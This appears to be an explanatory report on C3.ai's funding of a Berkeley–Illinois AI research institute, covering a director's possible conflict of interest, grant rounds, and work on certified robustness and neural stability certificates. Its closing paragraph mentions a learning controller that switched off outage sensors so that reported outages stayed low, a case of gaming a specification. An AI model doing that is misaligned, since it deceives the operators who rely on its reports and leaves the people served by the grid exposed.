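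The *Prospectus* does not list the Institute under related-party transactions. That section covers deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or other insider has a material interest, and C3.ai's pledge was far above the threshold. C3.ai probably did not think Sastry had a material personal interest in the pledge, since the money was for a research consortium. The *Prospectus* does disclose the pledge elsewhere, and its short biography of Sastry mentions his post at the Institute.

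### Whether the safeguards were enough

The worry is that someone with a personal stake in C3.ai helped choose the topics, and perhaps the winners, of research that C3.ai was paying for. This could matter even if he did nothing improper. For example, the executive committee might have to choose between a call for proposals on AI for power grids, which C3.ai's customers would like, and one on whether companies become too dependent on a single AI supplier. A co-director with C3.ai shares might sincerely think power grids were the better choice, but nobody, including him, could be sure that the shares had no effect.

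No public evidence shows that Sastry steered a grant to C3.ai's advantage. Some real protections also existed, but they covered different parts of the process.

Review by academics from several universities protects well against favouritism in choosing winners, since a weak proposal that suited C3.ai would have to convince reviewers with no seat on the company's board. It helps less with the choice of topics, because reviewers can compare only the proposals they receive. If the call for proposals never mentions dependence on a single supplier, they are unlikely to see a proposal about it.

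With a second host, Sastry could not set the topics alone. Srikant was not a C3.ai director, and Illinois had its own researchers to support. But both universities relied on the same money, which C3.ai could review every year, and both had long-standing ties to Siebel. A co-director at Illinois could more easily counter Sastry's personal bias than counter the universities' shared wish to keep the main donor happy.

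Open publication prevented C3.ai from owning the results or suppressing those it disliked. This was probably the most valuable protection, because it did not depend on anyone's good judgement. It could not help with research that the Institute never funded. C3.ai still benefited, since it could use the free results like anyone else and gained new users for its software.

The obvious extra step would have been for Sastry to withdraw from decisions that affected C3.ai's business. C3.ai's filings do not mention such an arrangement, or any Berkeley review of his two roles under the university's conflict-of-interest rules. Berkeley may well have conducted one, as universities often handle these matters privately. If it did, publishing the terms would have been an easy way to address much of the concern.

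C3.ai saw commercial value in the connection. C3 AI's *Capabilities Statement* (2023), a sales document aimed at American defence and intelligence agencies, lists Sastry among the experts on the company's "Board of Directors and Advisory Board". It also credits C3.ai with founding the Institute, which it cites as proof of the company's "deep connections to world-class academics". Sastry's seat on the board may have helped bring the money to Berkeley, but there is no public record that he proposed the Institute or negotiated the pledge.

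### After the first five years

The five years covered by the pledge ended in 2025, and it is unclear whether C3.ai paid the full $57.25 million, which it was still advertising in March 2022. According to its accounts, it had $45.8 million left to contribute at the end of April 2020, exactly one-fifth less than the original pledge, which suggests that it had paid the first year's share. By the end of that October, $44.6 million remained, so it had contributed about $12.65 million.

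C3.ai's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts for the year to April 2026, lists future spending of $379.8 million on cloud services and $61.6 million on professional services, but no further grants to the Institute. The company had probably either finished paying its pledge or let the rest lapse, though the note does not show which. It also gives no sign of a second pledge.

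The Institute's fate is equally uncertain. The University of Illinois webpage *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute* lists the Institute as a research unit with an office in Urbana, but the page is undated, and universities often leave such pages up after a programme ends. There is no clear public record that the Institute closed or that another funder took over.

Sastry had left C3.ai's board by August 2026, but it is unclear when. The term he sought in 2021 would have ended in 2024. If he left then, his two roles overlapped for most of the period the pledge covered.

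## What the Institute funded, and how much of it was about trustworthy AI

The Institute made its awards in three main rounds, each with its own theme.

| Theme | Announced | Awards | Cash | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | June 2020 | 26 | $5.4 million | $208,000 |
| Energy and climate security | June 2021 | 21 | $4.4 million | $210,000 |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | March 2022 | 24 | $6.5 million | $271,000 |
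| All three | | 71 | $16.3 million | $230,000 |

The awards total about 28 per cent of the $57.25 million in cash that C3.ai pledged over five years. If C3.ai had paid the pledge evenly, it would have paid about $34 million in three years, and the awards come to less than half of that.

The Institute also awarded less than it had offered. The second call offered up to $5 million, according to UChicago CS. It drew 52 proposals, and two in five were funded. The third call offered up to $10 million, according to *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces Call for Proposals* (2021), but the winners received $6.5 million.

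There is no clear public record of a fourth round. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at Illinois, lists no news about the Institute after the December 2021 call. But its list omits the March 2022 awards, so it is weak evidence that there was no fourth round.

Berkeley researchers led 19 of the 71 projects and Illinois researchers led 20, so the two host universities together led 55 per cent. Both have large engineering faculties and may simply have applied more often.

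### From using AI to protecting it

Most projects in the first two rounds used AI as a tool for other problems. The COVID-19 projects in *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces COVID-19 Awards* (2020) include models of how the virus spreads, searches for drugs and analysis of medical scans. The Institute had already announced three of them in April, with about $1 million between them, in *C3.ai DTI Announces 1st Grant Winners for Using AI to Mitigate COVID-19* (2020).

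Three other COVID-19 projects did deal with whether people could rely on the AI. Rayid Ghani at Carnegie Mellon studied fairness in machine learning for pandemic policy, and Jennifer Listgarten at Berkeley worked on "trustworthy drug discovery". Oluwasanmi Koyejo at Illinois worked on secure federated learning, which lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records.

The energy round was similar. *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces AI for Energy and Climate Security Grantees* lists work on floating seaweed farms that store carbon, wildfire risk and controlling grid voltage. Three awards dealt with cyberattacks on power systems, mostly using machine learning as part of the defence. The heading "Resilient Energy Systems" covered weaknesses that AI might introduce, but one of the two projects under it aimed to predict cascading power failures and the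 other to make grids more resilient with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

The third round was the first to ask in any depth how people might attack AI itself. Its 24 awards came under eight headings:

| Heading | Awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Resilience | 4 | AI that withstands deliberate attack |
| Anomaly Detection | 3 | Early signs of intrusion or data theft |
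| Advanced Persistent Threats | 2 | Intruders who stay hidden in a network |
| Securing Critical Cyber-Physical Infrastructure | 5 | Protection of power grids and similar systems |
| Forensics | 3 | Tracing an attack to its source |
| Securing Emerging Financial Infrastructure | 2 | Attacks on decentralised finance and blockchains |
| Vulnerability Identification | 2 | Unknown malware and software flaws |
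| Insider Threats | 3 | Staff who cause harm, deliberately or not |

The four AI Resilience awards funded Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon to work on provably robust AI, John Kubiatowicz at Berkeley on machine learning that stays secure in the presence of adversaries, Bo Li at Illinois on a resilient learning system spread over many computers, and Ben Zhao at Chicago on finding the limits of how robust any classifier can be.

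Zhao also won a Forensics award that belongs with these. According to the University of Chicago, the plan was to trace an attack on a neural network back to its cause, such as corrupted training data. The reasoning was that attackers usually break new machine-learning defences soon after their release, so investigators need a way to find out what went wrong.

How much of the Institute's research was about trustworthy AI depends on what "trustworthy" means. TRUST used the word mainly to mean security and privacy. In that sense, 27 of the 71 awards qualify: the whole third round and the three power-grid awards. If we count only projects that tried to make the AI itself reliable, the number falls to about ten: the five awards just described, the three from the COVID-19 round, and projects by Chuchu Fan at MIT and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley. This is a rough count, based largely on project titles.

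Commenting on the third call, Sastry said that AI and machine learning "offer the best opportunity to design robust defensive systems". He was thinking of AI mainly as a means of defence, which fits his earlier work at TRUST. The call's 13 suggested topics had the same emphasis, and only one was about making AI resist attack. But a quotation in a press release is weak evidence of his priorities, and he chose the topics with others.

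Another suggested topic was "concentration risk" in the software supply chain, which is close to the question of whether companies depend too heavily on one supplier. This awkward subject made the list despite C3.ai's funding, but none of the 24 winning titles mentions it.

### Proofs against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make an AI system give a wrong answer. For example, a malware detector might catch a malicious file but miss it after its writer changes a few bytes. A detector that passes tests against known attacks may still fail against a new one. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the system's answer for a particular input, so it covers even undiscovered attacks within that limit.

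Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built a malware detector with this kind of guarantee. It scores each file and flags those scoring above zero as malware. The network's design makes the score a convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so its value and slope at one point limit how quickly it can fall.

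Suppose the file is a single number x and its score is x² − 4. At x = 4 the score is 12 and the slope is 8, so the tangent reaches zero after a move of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Any change smaller than 1.5 is guaranteed to leave the file flagged. The score actually reaches zero at x = 2, a move of 2, so the guarantee is conservative but always correct. The real detector does the same calculation with one number for each byte of the file.

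The calculation took about 0.003 seconds per file. Randomised smoothing, a common alternative that tests thousands of randomly altered copies of each input, took nearly two minutes and guaranteed safety only against changes about a hundredth as large. But Pfrommer and colleagues did not expect the detector to be immediately useful in practice. A malware writer can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without changing what the program does. The guarantee also does not stop the detector from flagging harmless files.

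This detector is loosely connected to the Institute through a separate project. One of the detector's designers, Somayeh Sojoudi of Berkeley, was on the team for an Institute award about cyberattacks on power systems, according to Digital Futures' *C3.ai DTI Announces AI to Transform Cybersecurity and Secure Critical Infrastructure Awards*.

Kolter and Li worked on the harder problem of checking networks that do not have such a convenient shape. With them, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, improved a tool that tries to prove that an image classifier will keep its answer when every pixel can change by a small amount. It works in stages:

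1. The tool works through the network layer by layer to find a lower limit on how far the correct label's score stays ahead of a rival's.
2. If that limit is above zero, no permitted change can put the rival ahead, and the proof is finished.
3. If it is below zero, the tool splits the problem into cases, according to whether particular neurons are on or off, and tries again.

The team added "cutting planes", inequalities that exclude combinations of values the network cannot produce. These inequalities tighten the limits, so the tool has fewer cases to check.

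The tool solved all 300 problems in one standard set, taking under five seconds on average. On a harder set of 30, it completed 23 proofs, compared with 11 for the best tools in the previous year's competition.

The results were worse for a classifier of small photographs that had been trained to resist attack. The tool proved that 48.5 per cent of the test images were safe when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A known attack had already shown that at most 50 per cent could be safe, so the low figure was due almost entirely to the classifier rather than the tool.

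The Institute can take little credit for this result, because most of the work was probably finished before its funding began. The third-round projects were due to start around June 1, and the study appeared in August 2022.

Zhao's award was about how much better a classifier could be. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found a way to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a fixed set of images that an attacker can alter. They link two images of different kinds, say a bird and a plane, if the attacker could turn both into the same picture. No classifier can reliably get both right, because it would have to give that one picture two labels. They calculate the lowest error rate from all such links.

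On a test with images of planes, birds and ships, a classifier trained with a leading method got about 60 per cent wrong under attacks of a strength at which the best possible classifier would get almost none wrong. The figure for the best possible classifier is calculated on a fixed set of training images, however, and a classifier that fitted them perfectly might do worse on new ones. All three researchers on Zhao's award worked on this study, but its listed funders are the National Science Foundation, DARPA and others, not the Institute.

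*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certified robustness has a long way to go before wide deployment. Research was continuing in October 2026, when *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) looked back on ten years of networks designed to be easy to certify. These networks limit how much their output can change when the input changes slightly.

### Neural certificates for connected systems

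Fan's project has the clearest link between an award and a published result. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, by Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, including Fan (2023), acknowledges funding from the Institute, and its title closely matches the award's. The paper addresses how to show that a large system of connected parts, such as a power grid or a line of automated trucks, will settle down instead of swinging out of control.

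Control theorists usually prove this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If that number always falls over time, the system must approach its target, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy and comes to rest at the bottom.

Connections between the parts make this harder. Suppose two machines have errors x and y, which change over time at these rates:

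x′ = −x + ay

y′ = −y + ax

Each machine corrects its own error, and a measures how strongly it is pushed off course by the other's. If a is zero, both errors shrink away. To see what happens otherwise, add the two equations and then subtract them:

(x + y)′ = (a − 1)(x + y)

(x − y)′ = −(1 + a)(x − y)

At a = 0.5, the sum and the difference shrink towards zero, so x and y do too. At a = 2, the sum grows without limit unless the two errors exactly cancel at the start. If x is 10 and y is 8, for example, x falls at a rate of 6 when a = 0.5 but rises at a rate of 6 when a = 2. Each machine is stable on its own in both cases, and only the strength of the connection differs.

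The function V = x² + y² is a Lyapunov function for the pair when a = 0.5. Its rate of change is −2x² − 2y² + 4axy, and 2xy is never more than x² + y², so V falls at a rate of at least V. This proves that the system settles. No such function exists when a = 2.

A single function for a hundred connected machines would be very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues instead give each part its own function and require that function to fall whenever its value exceeds a set fraction of the largest value among its neighbours. In the example, these functions could be x² and y². At a = 0.5, the larger error always shrinks, because the push from the smaller error is at most half as strong as the larger error's own correction. If every part meets the condition, the whole system is stable, and each part can be checked using information only about itself and its neighbours.

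The team trained neural networks to act as both the controllers and the Lyapunov functions. They sampled random states of the system and penalised the networks wherever the condition failed. Similar parts could share a network, so a controller trained on five trucks could run a line of 100 without further training, and one trained on four drones could run 100.

In these large tests, the method's errors were up to 75 per cent smaller than those of reinforcement learning. But in a network of five small power grids, one reinforcement-learning method that also used a Lyapunov function did better.

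The proof had an important gap because the training checked the condition only at sampled states. The condition could fail between them, so the team called their functions "candidate" Lyapunov functions. The method also needs the equations that govern each part, and a network can grow only if its new parts are connected in the same pattern as the old ones. Although the award was for securing infrastructure, the experiments measured how closely vehicles and grids kept to their targets, not how they would perform under attack.

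*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) begins to close the gap with certificates that a computer checks over a whole range of states. Finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The proposed remedy is to verify a small system and reuse its certificates, without rechecking them, in larger systems with a suitable structure.

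### Sastry's work on verified AI

Four years before the Institute opened, Sastry had helped set out a broader programme for proving AI systems safe. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines verified AI as AI with strong, ideally provable, assurance that it meets mathematically stated requirements. A proof needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a precise statement of the property to be proved. The paper identifies five difficulties: modelling the surroundings, stating the requirements, modelling a system that learns, building sufficiently powerful tools for training and checking, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Stating the requirements is difficult because, for instance, it may be impossible to define exactly what counts as a person in a car's camera image. The paper suggests stating a requirement for the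 whole car instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while it is moving.

Seshia's award in the third round, "Semantic Adversarial Analysis for Secure Critical Infrastructure", seems to have had a narrower aim. The phrase "semantic adversarial" comes from his earlier work, including *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, which *VERIFAI* (2019) cites. It probably refers to realistic changes to a scene, such as moving a car, rather than noise added to pixels. In 2016 Seshia and colleagues had already recommended searching for realistic inputs that make a whole system violate its requirements. Such a search can find dangerous failures, but unlike a proof, it can't show that none remain.

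The 2016 paper is better evidence of Sastry's interest in safe AI than anything he said for the Institute, because he co-wrote it. It does not show that he chose Seshia's project. A co-director who had collaborated with an applicant would normally have reason to stay out of that decision.

### What a proof leaves open

All these guarantees depend on a model of the system. If a truck's brakes wear out, the equations behind its certificate no longer describe it, so the proof no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues proposed that a system should monitor its own assumptions while it runs and, when necessary, hand control to a simpler, verified backup. This handles some changes, provided that the designers chose the right assumptions to monitor.

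Even if the model is accurate, the proved property may not be the one people want. In the truck example, the target is for each truck to be equally far from the one in front and the one behind. Trucks driving two metres apart at motorway speed would fully meet that target. Similarly, a car that never moves would satisfy the rule about keeping its distance while moving.

The mismatch can be harder to notice in a system that learns. The controller in the earlier TRUST example switched off the sensors that report power cuts, so someone could correctly prove that it keeps reported outages low.
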